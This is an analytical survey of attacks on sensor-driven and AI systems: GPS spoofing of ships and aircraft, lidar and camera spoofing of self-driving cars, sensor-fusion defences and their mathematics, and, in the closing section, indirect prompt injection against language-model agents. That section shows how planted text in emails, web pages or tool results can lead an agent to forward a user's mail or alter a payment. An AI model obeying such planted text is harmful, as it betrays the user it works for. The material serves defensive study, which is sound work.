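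Even that may not be enough. Bhatti and Humphreys recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which went off course without any attack after leaving Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. The cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the navigation system began to extrapolate from the last known position using only compass and speed. The crew had learned to trust a system that had always been right, and nobody noticed the error, even though they misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. The ship was 31 kilometres off course when it ran aground near Nantucket.

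A ship can compare its GPS position with dead reckoning, an estimate based on compass, speed and time. The trouble is that real currents also make the two disagree. An alarm sensitive enough to catch a slow attack would go off constantly in ordinary weather. Bhatti and Humphreys designed a detector that raises one false alarm a month on average, and calculated how often the worst plausible attack would push a ship past its safety limit before the alarm sounded:

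| Distance the ship can safely stray | Chance that the worst attack goes unnoticed until then |
|---|---|
| 400 metres or less | over 90% |
| 3 kilometres | about 67% |
| 7 kilometres or more | close to zero |

The check is therefore useful on the open sea but nearly useless at a harbour entrance. The team later ran a version of the detector on the yacht's recorded data. The detector missed the slow stage completely, but caught the fast stage soon enough for four of the five starting times they tried.

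Detection in the receiver looks more promising. In 2014 a group from Cornell University brought a detector aboard the same yacht. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *A Red Team, A Blue Team, and the White Rose* (2014) reports that the detector recognised genuine signals and identified the attacks after the receiver had been pulled to a false position. For cars, software can compare the reported position with what the camera and motion sensors show. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) found that two models caught all 20 simulated attacks in which a stationary car appeared to be moving. On simulated attacks meant to make a car overshoot, one model caught 56 of 60 video clips and the other caught 53.

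### Lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light covers the distance twice, so an echo that returns after time $t$ comes from an object at distance

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

The lidar repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of distance readings. It treats every pulse it receives as an echo of one it sent. Someone who aims a laser at the sensor can therefore add false points, which may create an obstacle that isn't there, or overwrite the genuine echoes, which may hide a real one.

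Automated driving adds lidar as an input channel, which human drivers have no use for, as Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They describe their work as the first security study of lidar perception in self-driving vehicles. They worked with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

Apollo first discards points that lie off the road and sorts the rest into a grid. For each cell, a neural network estimates the probability that it belongs to an obstacle. The software then joins likely cells into objects, tracks them between scans, predicts where they will go, and plans a route. False points change the route only if their effect carries through all of these steps. Earlier researchers had inserted false points into a lidar's readings, but when Cao and colleagues tried those methods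 on Apollo, none made the software detect an obstacle.

The researchers succeeded only by shaping the false points to suit the neural network, which required full access to it. They tested the attack on 300 lidar scans from a 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California. A false obstacle appeared in 43.3% of cases, averaged over weaker and stronger versions of the attack. The often-quoted figure of about 75% applies to the strongest version, which used as many false points as the team could reliably produce in the laboratory. A real car returns many more points, but the false ones were enough partly because Apollo counted real reflections from the road surface as part of the false object.

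To see what a car would do, the team fed successful examples into Apollo's simulator. In one scenario the car braked from 43 km/h to zero within a second, and in another it stayed at a traffic light that had turned green. The simulator has no physics engine, so the simulated car does exactly what it plans, and the results show the software's decisions rather than how a real car would move. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second means slowing by 12 m/s per second, which is more than most road cars can manage. Cao and colleagues say they did not show the attack working on a real road, where someone would have to keep a laser aimed at a small sensor on a moving car.

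Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) largely solved the aiming problem. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* describes their roadside device, which automatically finds, tracks and aims at a lidar from up to 110 metres away. In earlier physical experiments the vehicle had moved at no more than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h on a private test road and tried to hide the pedestrian from the detection software.

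In their main result, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time down to a distance of 20 metres, roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h excluding reaction time. This was against a lidar that cannot mark its own pulses. They also attacked a model that marks its pulses to tell its own echoes from those of other lidars. The table gives their results at 60 km/h and shows how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

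| Distance to the pedestrian | Lidar without marked pulses: found, no attack | Hidden by attack | Lidar with marked pulses: found, no attack | Hidden by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
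| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

The result for the first lidar is strong because the software reliably found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres until the attack began, but the sample is small. There were four runs at each speed. At 60 km/h, a lidar that scans ten times a second makes only about 24 scans between 30 and 20 metres over four runs, so a rate of 96% probably means the software found the pedestrian in one of those scans. For the second lidar, the figures at close range are weak evidence of the attack's effect, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack.

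A person drove the car in all of these high-speed runs, so they show what the software failed to detect, not what a self-driving car would have done. To test that, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at about 5 km/h during the attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

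This is probably the best public evidence that lidar spoofing can cause a crash, but it has limits. The vehicle used an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the method that created the wall, though not every method of hiding objects. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they say that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. Their device was expensive, and they tested it only on a straight, flat road. They also think the attack would be easy to notice, since it works much like jamming and leaves a distinctive pattern in the point cloud. A car that detected the pattern could at least slow down. Other kinds of sensor might also help, although an attacker could target more than one. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulates such an attack on a camera and a lidar.

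Some vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves by matching the point cloud to a stored map. The position estimate needs to be accurate to within centimetres, because there is usually less than a metre between a car and the lane markings. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes the first physical attack on this function, which misled a moving robot about its position over a long route. Unlike a phantom wall, this kind of error gives the planning software nothing unusual to react to, because the road still looks clear even though the vehicle is in the wrong place on it.

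### Cameras and road signs

A camera measures the light at each point of its image, and road-sign recognition software uses patterns learned from many photographs to identify a stop sign from those measurements. This relies on the features that distinguish signs in the photographs also distinguishing them on the road. A printed sticker can cause an error by adding a pattern that the software has learned to associate with something else, or with nothing. A human driver would most likely still recognise the stop sign and stop.

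Researchers have reported high success rates for such stickers since 2018, mostly on software they had chosen themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the stickers also work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024, which all show the driver the signs they recognise. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), which makes five pairs of car and sign.

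The team reproduced three published methods for hiding signs and designed stickers with each, using two publicly available recognition programs as stand-ins for the cars' secret ones. That gave 30 combinations, and they drove past each altered sign three times. Every attempt succeeded in two combinations and failed in the other 28, so 6.67% of runs succeeded overall. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for those methods on unfamiliar software.

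The results were less predictable than the average suggests. The method with the best record, 89.8% in its original paper, failed on all four cars. One of the two successes came from a method that had managed only 18.9%. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, so in that function a commercial product was weaker than the academic software. An attacker who knew which sticker worked on which car could presumably rely on the attack, but putting a sticker on a random sign would mostly achieve nothing.

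All the test runs took place on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun, at 5 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. The systems were also designed to assist a driver, and failing to show a stop sign on the dashboard is a smaller problem when a person is watching the road than when nobody is.

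### Why laboratory success shrinks on the road

An attacker aiming a laser at a moving car's sensor has to deal with distance and speed. At 100 metres, a slight aiming error puts the beam metres away from the sensor. Sato and colleagues, however, saw no clear loss of success as the car went faster, and at some distances the attack succeeded more often at 60 km/h than at 10 km/h. With enough engineering, an attacker can overcome both problems, although the work makes the attack expensive.

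Time is harder to overcome. A vehicle looks at the same object again and again as it approaches, and a hidden object has to stay hidden. Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ on each of $n$ occasions, independently, and that one correct detection is enough to give the object away. Then the chance of hiding it throughout is

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,n}$$

An attack with a 50% chance of working on each of five independent occasions has about a 3% chance of working on all five. Real occasions aren't independent, since a sticker that works at 20 metres often works at 19. A driving system may also ignore a single detection. But having to work repeatedly still lowers an attack's chance of success, which explains how it can do well on individual images and badly on a whole drive.

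Some cars strengthen this effect by storing signs they have detected. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking software, which links an object from one image to the next, keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. These three cars evidently stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that location. A single detection is then enough for the car to register the sign, so a sticker meant to hide it has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. When the team recalculated published results to account for this storage, some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the software.

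Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. If a car remembers whatever it has seen once, then a false sign needs to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-p)^{\,n}$$

With the same numbers as before, this comes to 97%. Wang and colleagues report that the gap between the two kinds of attack can be that large. In one published pair of attacks, faking a sign succeeded two to five times as often as hiding one. Lidar attacks show the same asymmetry. A few scans of a phantom wall may be enough to make a car brake hard, while a pedestrian has to be hidden for seconds without interruption. Wang's team tried only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so the low success rate is not evidence that those cars resist fake signs.

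Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. No sticker worked on the car that lost signs from memory within 20 seconds, while two worked on one of the three cars that retained them. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor but leave other causes undetermined because they could not inspect the manufacturers' software.

### Navigation interference in the field

The experiments so far were all staged by researchers with permission, but ships and aircraft encounter interference with satellite navigation every day. Much of this interference is jamming, which drowns out the signal, rather than spoofing. Jamming is easier to do, and it is easier to notice because the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position.

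EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites a regional report from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, which counted 36,253 cases of interference between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Of these, 25,756 were jamming and 10,497 were spoofing, but spoofing was growing much faster. A separate working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing between mid-July and mid-August 2024, about four times the number of spoofing cases the regional report counted in 21 months. The two datasets cover different things, but the gap suggests that reported cases are a poor guide to the total.

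Not all of the more recent figures show an increase. According to Nozare.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026), Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 GPS disruptions in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025. It recorded 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The service says that the disruptions began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and are probably connected to it, which would mean that most of the affected aircraft were not the intended targets.

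Interference also seems to be reaching new places. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reported a significant disruption on November 9. Later that month, Martinsen (2026), in *140 fly ramt af jamming*, described jamming that affected 140 aircraft between Denmark and Britain, possibly in the same episode. The article quoted a remark that nobody had seen anything like it so far west. A Russian warship was at the centre of the affected area, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was responsible.

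Flights have mostly coped with GPS interference so far. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio, then approached from another direction and landed on time on a different runway. Latvia's aviation authority says the disruptions do not endanger flights because aircraft have several navigation systems. However, ICAO warns that interference can also degrade the equipment that alerts pilots to high ground, and that it adds to the workload of pilots and controllers. In the United States, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, by the government's auditor, GAO, found in November 2026 that the aviation regulator has more work to do to protect the communications systems that coordinate flights.

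Ships are also exposed, even far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach got on the radio during interference on the night of January 29, 2026. These ships and airliners had crews aboard, as the yacht did in 2013. Attackers target satellite navigation far more often than any other channel, but crews with other instruments have kept the damage per attempt low. An unmanned ship or aircraft would receive the same false signals through the same kind of antenna, and whether it did worse would depend on what else it could check them against.

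## Whether extra sensors add risk or reduce it

A ship with a second positioning instrument can use it to check its satellite receiver, but false data may also reach the ship's software through that instrument. Which effect matters more depends largely on how the software combines the readings, a step engineers call sensor fusion.

### Three sensors and four rules

Suppose a car has three sensors that each report whether an obstacle is ahead, and that an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying each one, independently of the others. If one false report is enough to make the car brake, the attack fails only when all three sensors escape it. The chance of success is

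$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

If two sensors must agree, the attacker has to falsify two of them, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

With a single sensor, the chance is 0.1. Adding two more nearly triples the risk under one rule and cuts it by almost three-quarters, to 0.028, under the other. For a reading such as a position, 0.028 is an upper limit, because two false sensors would also have to give matching values.

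Voting stops helping if the attacker usually succeeds in falsifying a sensor. If the attacker has probability $p$ of falsifying each sensor, a majority vote of three sensors is wrong with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is below $p$ only if $p$ is less than one half. At 60% per sensor, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time.

So far the attacker has wanted the car to brake for nothing. An attacker who wants to hide a real obstacle faces the opposite odds:

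| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | False obstacle succeeds | Hiding a real obstacle succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor | 10% | 10% |
| any one of three sensors | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| at least two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| all three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A designer who thinks hitting a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing might reasonably choose the second rule, even though it makes false obstacles easier to create. Whether the extra sensors add risk then depends on the type of attack.

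The effort term in Manadhata and colleagues' attack-surface measure covers only access rights, so an extra sensor always increases the total, even if a voting rule has cut the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 2.8%.

### How many false sensors software can correct

If three sensors measure the distance to the same wall and read 50, 50 and 20 metres, and at most one is wrong, the distance must be 50, because a distance of 20 would make two of them wrong. With only two sensors, reading 50 and 20, you could tell that one was wrong, but not which one to discard.

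More generally, correcting $q$ false sensors that measure the same quantity takes at least $2q+1$ sensors. With only $2q$, an attacker could make half of them read 20 when the truth is 50, and the readings would look the same if the truth were 20 and the other half were false. One more sensor puts the correct ones in the majority. Detecting $q$ false sensors takes only $q+1$, because at least one is correct, and the false ones either contradict it or agree with it and do no harm.

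Real machines are more complicated because their sensors measure different things and the quantities change over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when software can still recover the truth. This problem has become known as secure state estimation. Their model is

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + e(t)$$

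The state $x$ lists the quantities that describe the machine, such as position and speed. The matrix $A$ describes how they change from one step to the next, and $C$ describes what each sensor measures. The attacker can add amounts $e$ of any size to the readings $y$, but only for a fixed set of at most $q$ sensors.

Fawzi and his co-authors proved that software can correct $q$ false sensors exactly when any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors at some point in the recording. As with the wall, if only $2q$ sensors can tell two states apart, an attacker can falsify half of them and produce a recording that fits both states equally well. Codes that let a receiver repair a damaged message must meet the same condition. A code's designer can add as much redundancy as the message needs, but the physics of a machine mostly fixes $A$.

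Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) gave an equivalent test that is easier to picture in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. Software can correct $q$ false sensors if and only if the system stays observable after losing any $2q$ of its sensors. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) showed in *On Redundant Observability* that staying observable after losing any $q$ sensors is enough to detect $q$ false ones.

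The number of sensors doesn't by itself determine how many false ones the software can correct. Suppose a train has five speedometers and two instruments that measure its position along the track. If all seven sensors measured the same quantity, the software could correct three false ones. But without the two position instruments, the system is no longer observable, because the speedometers show how far the train has moved but not where it started. The software therefore can't correct even one false position instrument. If one places the train two kilometres ahead of the other for the whole journey, the readings from all five speedometers are consistent with both.

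Fawzi and colleagues also proved that this is mathematically unusual. For almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, software can correct the highest possible number of false sensors, which is the largest whole number below half the total. Engineers, however, tend to buy several cheap sensors that measure the easy quantity rather than choosing sensors at random. Waiting more than $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of state variables, doesn't let software correct any more false sensors.

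Checking the condition for a particular machine can take a lot of computation, because the simplest method may have to examine every subset of the sensors, and 20 sensors have more than a million subsets. Finding the true state is also hard in general, so Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster method that works under stricter conditions. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes another shortcut, which splits the state into parts and takes a majority vote on each. This also needs a stricter condition, roughly that enough individual sensors can determine each part.

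All these results depend on a limit on the number of false sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a review, explains that each new sensor adds a reading but also an unknown, the amount by which an attacker may have altered that reading. Without a limit, no number of sensors or length of recording is enough to determine these unknowns. The review justifies the limit on the grounds that large systems spread their sensors over a wide area and attackers have limited resources. That is plausible for a power grid but less so for a car, whose sensors are within a few metres of one another and observe the same street. An attacker who can reach one of them may also be able to reach the rest.

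### One false source against the others

Self-driving cars usually combine satellite navigation with a lidar that matches its surroundings to a stored map, and motion sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Many engineers expected this to defeat GPS spoofing, because the false signal is only one source among several. Shen, Won and colleagues tested this in *Drift with Devil* (2020) on the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo, which self-driving taxis in China were already using.

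The software is based on a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its last position and its motion, and then moves the prediction some way towards each new measurement. For a single coordinate the correction is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z - \hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the prediction, $z$ the measurement, and $P$ and $R$ are their variances, which express how uncertain each of them is. If both are equally uncertain, the filter moves halfway to the measurement. If the prediction is nine times as uncertain, it moves 90% of the way.

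Before this step, the filter usually tests whether the measurement is too far from the prediction to be believable. A common rule is to reject or partly discount it if

$$\frac{(z-\hat{x})^2}{P+R} > 3.841$$

Under both formulas, the attacker benefits when the filter's prediction is uncertain. A large $P$ lets a more distant false position pass the test and gives that position more weight.

Fusion did help most of the time. Shen and colleagues first looked for the largest error that false GPS signals could cause at different moments of a recorded drive. In 71% of cases it was less than 50 centimetres, which is too small to put a car off the road (more than 90 centimetres) or into the oncoming lane (more than 2.4 metres). In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially. The estimate moved so far towards the false position that the filter began to reject the correct measurements from the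 other sources. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

They then designed an attack to exploit it and ran it on six recordings of real drives. With two minutes and the best settings for each recording, at least 97% of attempts in every recording produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% produced one large enough to put it in the wrong lane. When the attacker had to find good settings in advance, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%, which are still high. However, the attack assumes that someone can track the car's true position throughout, and the team tested it only on recorded data.

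The train example partly explains the result. The motion sensors show how the car has moved but not where it is on the map, so only two of the sources give an absolute position. Two are enough to detect one false source but not to correct it. In any case, the Kalman filter weighs each measurement by its supposed accuracy rather than taking a majority vote, and false GPS signals can appear just as accurate as real ones.

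Software that detects obstacles has a related problem. Many current systems merge camera and lidar data inside a neural network before detecting objects from either one, which leaves no separate results to compare. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) disturbed only the camera images in six such systems. The systems' average confidence score for a targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, even though the lidar data was undisturbed and lidar contributes more to their accuracy. In the two most sensitive systems, disturbing the background also made them lose other objects nearby, and a standard measure of overall detection accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353. These are drops in scores, not attack success rates, so one can't compare them directly with the 97% for navigation.

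In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined five camera-radar systems, altering one sensor's data at a time in a public dataset of recorded drives. The table gives changes calculated from their results for the weakest and strongest settings of one kind of camera blur, and for the loss of 70% of the radar points.

| System | What the figures measure | Weakest blur | Strongest blur | 70% of radar points missing |
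|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | accuracy in detecting objects | −20% | −25% | −3% |
| CRN | accuracy in detecting objects | −14% | −25% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (the more accurate of two versions) | error in estimated distance | +48% | +175% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | error in estimated distance | +251% | +412% | +3% |
| DORN | error in estimated distance | +104% | +333% | +2% |

Attacks on the radar hardly matter (last column) because the software relies mainly on the camera and filters out most radar points that do not fit the image. For the same reason, the radar can't make up for a bad image. On these figures, the five systems behave much more like a car with one sensor than like a car with two that check each other. The blurs were fairly crude and were not tailored to the software.

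Comparing sensor readings before merging them would help only with quantities that both sensors measure. A camera does not measure distance directly, so it is hard to use one to check a lidar's reading of how far away a car is. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack on the lidar alone that defeats fusion by keeping the false data consistent with the camera image.

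### One cause that affects every sensor

The calculation with three sensors assumed that falsifying one does not make it easier to falsify another. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to violate this assumption. The earlier attacks the team knew of worked on only one sensor. A sticker changes how a sign looks to a camera but not its shape, and laser attacks had misled lidars but not cameras. An object's shape affects both sensors' readings, so the team designed objects, such as a slightly battered traffic cone, that neither sensor's software would detect.

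The attack succeeded against the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware more than 90% of the time, in tests that inserted each of three types of object into 100 recorded driving scenes. The attacker needed full knowledge of the software. The objects succeeded about 75% of the time against fusion software they were not designed for. The researchers also printed an object and drove towards it with a real lidar, and the lidar's software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup with both sensors, the object escaped detection at 85 to 90% of the 20 positions tested. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

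A small extension of the earlier calculation shows how much a shared cause matters. Let $c$ be the chance that one cause falsifies all three sensors together, and $r$ the chance that the attacker otherwise falsifies each one separately. A vote of three then goes wrong with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,(3r^2 - 2r^3)$$

Suppose the total risk for each sensor stays at 10%. With no shared cause, the vote goes wrong 2.8% of the time. This rises to 3.3% if $c$ is 1%, and to 5.8% if $c$ is 5%. If $c$ is 10%, the sensors always fail together, and three are no better than one. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring the risk below $c$, because the shared cause affects them too. Once the risk is near $c$, a designer would do better to replace one sensor with a different type than to add a fourth.

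Sensor fusion can itself create a shared cause of failure, because all the data pass through the same software. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) makes this point in a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Only seven of the studies targeted systems that combine sensors. Sixteen recommended using several sensors as a defence, often without evidence that this would stop the attack in question. Fusion may still help on the road despite the published attacks, since most researchers have tested open-source software or recorded data, and robotaxi companies may combine their sensors more carefully.

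### False alarms and needless stops

Ordinary sensor noise can cause false alarms. If the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold of 3.841 in the Kalman filter's test rejects 5% of genuine measurements. At one measurement per second, that is 180 an hour. This does little harm if the filter just ignores those measurements, but a car that stopped each time would stop every 20 seconds on average. To get one false alarm an hour, the designer would have to tolerate deviations of about 3.6 standard deviations instead of 2, which would also let an attacker introduce almost twice as large a deviation without setting off the alarm.

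Lee and colleagues considered noise that never exceeds a known limit. The designer can then avoid false alarms entirely, but small falsifications go unnoticed. If two distance sensors are each accurate to within 1 metre, genuine readings can differ by up to 2 metres, so the check has to accept any false reading within 2 metres of the genuine one. A falsification small enough to pass can cause only a limited error in the estimate, but even a 2-metre error could take a car off the road.

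Requiring sensors to agree can also make a car ignore a correct warning. Designers add radar partly because it works in fog and darkness, when cameras do badly. But if only the radar detects a stopped lorry in thick fog, a car that requires two of its three sensors to agree will keep going. A sensor is valuable when it covers a gap left by the others, but the others can't confirm what it reports there.

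A second sensor makes the car harder to mislead but can make it easier to stop. Suppose again that an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying each sensor, and that the car stops whenever the two conflict. The attacker falsifies both, and so misleads the car, only 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single sensor. But 18% of the time the attacker falsifies exactly one, which makes the car stop. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a vehicle behind may fail to brake in time, as Cao and colleagues point out. With a third independent sensor, the car can discard the one that disagrees and drive on, at least until it reaches a safe place to stop.

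## How web pages and tools can take over a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox search, and reading what they return. It can treat the returned text as information or as instructions, whereas a car's software treats a lidar reading as a distance even when a false reading makes the car brake for nothing. The agent may open a page to look up a price, find a sentence that looks like a request from its user, and do what the sentence asks.

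### One cycle of an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out from her email when the plumber is coming and to add the visit to her calendar. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. The agent program assembles a text called the context. It starts with the developer's guidelines and a description of each tool, and the program adds the user's request.
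2. The program sends the whole context to the model, which replies with a decision. Here it decides to search the mailbox.
3. The program runs the search tool, which fetches the matching emails.
4. The program adds the emails to the end of the context.
5. The program sends the longer context back to the model, which chooses the next action, such as creating a calendar entry. This goes on until the model judges the task complete.

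Write $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action the model $M$ chooses, and $o_t$ for the text that the tool returns. Leaving out the randomness in the model's choices, the cycle is

$$a_t = M(c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \,\Vert\, a_t \,\Vert\, o_t$$

where $\Vert$ means "followed by". An outsider cannot write the guidelines or the user's request. But anyone who knows the user's address can write part of $o_t$, and one step later that text is part of what the model bases its decision on. If one of the emails contains a request to forward the user's recent messages, the model may do that instead of creating the calendar entry. Planted text can also leave the choice of tool alone and change a detail, such as the recipient of a payment, or it can distort the answer that the user finally reads.

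Planted text normally stays in the agent's context for the rest of the task. A chatbot that reads one page and answers makes one decision with that text in its context, while an agent that continues for forty steps makes forty and reads more outside text along the way. Longer unattended runs therefore increase exposure even when the agent's channels and permissions stay the same.

### Why models have no enforced boundary

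Conventional programs had a similar weakness. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and some programs ran them. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database treats the entry as data even if it looks like a command. A language model has no separate input for instructions. Developers mark where the user's request and each tool result begin and end, and train models to obey the request and treat the result as information. But the model only learns a tendency to respect those marks, and nothing in the program forces it to.

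Choi and colleagues express this as an equation. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the data that outsiders cannot alter, $D_U$ the untrusted data, and $D_A$ the attacker's addition to it. A planted instruction works if

$$M\big(I,\ (D_T,\ D_U \Vert D_A)\big) \approx M\big(I \Vert D_A,\ (D_T,\ D_U)\big)$$

The left side is the model's output when the attacker's text is in an email or on a web page, and the right side is its output when the same text is in the instructions. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference rule would instead require the left side to equal the output with $D_A$ deleted.

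The attacker's text can also pass for trusted data:

$$M\big(I,\ (D_T,\ D_U \Vert D_A)\big) \approx M\big(I,\ (D_T \Vert D_A,\ D_U)\big)$$

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. In an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. If the body imitates the format in which the agent receives its mail, the model may believe that it has received a second email from someone the user trusts. Language models often accept even a rough imitation, whereas an ordinary program would accept only an exact one. The agent then carries on with the user's task but relies on false facts. In the team's tests, defences that stopped nearly all planted instructions let through up to half of these attacks, so teaching a model to ignore such instructions would not be enough.

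The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that programmers may never fully fix prompt injection as they did SQL injection, in which attackers enter database commands into web forms. Google's security team takes a similar view. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

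### The first systematic account

Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a stranger could also inject prompts by leaving text where an application would retrieve it. They named this attack indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of how attackers could deliver it and what it could do. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and hidden text on that page could influence it.

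Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed. They also expected greater autonomy to make the problem worse, and one of their observations supports this. An attacker may need to state only a goal, because the model can work out the steps itself, for instance by running further searches to find support for a false claim. A hijacked agent can therefore plan as well for the attacker as it does for its user. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising that a request did not come from its user.

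### Who can write to each channel

The channels differ in who can write to them and in what remains after the agent finishes its session.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | the site's operator, and people who post listings or comments | the text on the page, ready for the next visit |
| Email and calendar invitations | anyone who has the user's address | the message, until the user deletes it |
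| Documents | anyone who can edit the file or send one | the text in the file |
| Screen images | whoever controls a page, window or picture on the screen | usually nothing in the agent |
| Tool descriptions | the tool's maker | the description, as long as the tool stays connected |
| Tool results | the tool's operator, and whoever wrote what the tool fetches | whatever remains at the source |
| Stored memory | the agent, and through it anyone who can write to another channel | the false entry, until someone removes it |
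| Messages from other agents | those agents' operators, and anyone who has taken over one of the agents | nothing, unless the receiving agent stores the message |

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a large public archive of the web for planted instructions. The sites' own operators had planted 80.6% of those they found, contributors such as people advertising jobs 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. Around 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers do not display, such as the technical headers that a server sends ahead of a page, so a user who checked the page first would not have seen them. Planted instructions also tend to stay up, since 65.8% of the affected pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained some then.

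Browsers prevent one website from reading the user's data on another, but agents that operate a browser can weaken this protection. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that every tool an agent uses to fetch pages, read files or make requests also moves data between zones that this rule was meant to separate. An agent that reads a stranger's page and then the user's mail connects the two, even though neither website is at fault.

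An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for the agent to visit, but an email or calendar invitation goes straight to the user's account. An agent that checks the inbox by itself may read the message before the user does. Gavish notes that such an attack may need no input from the user.

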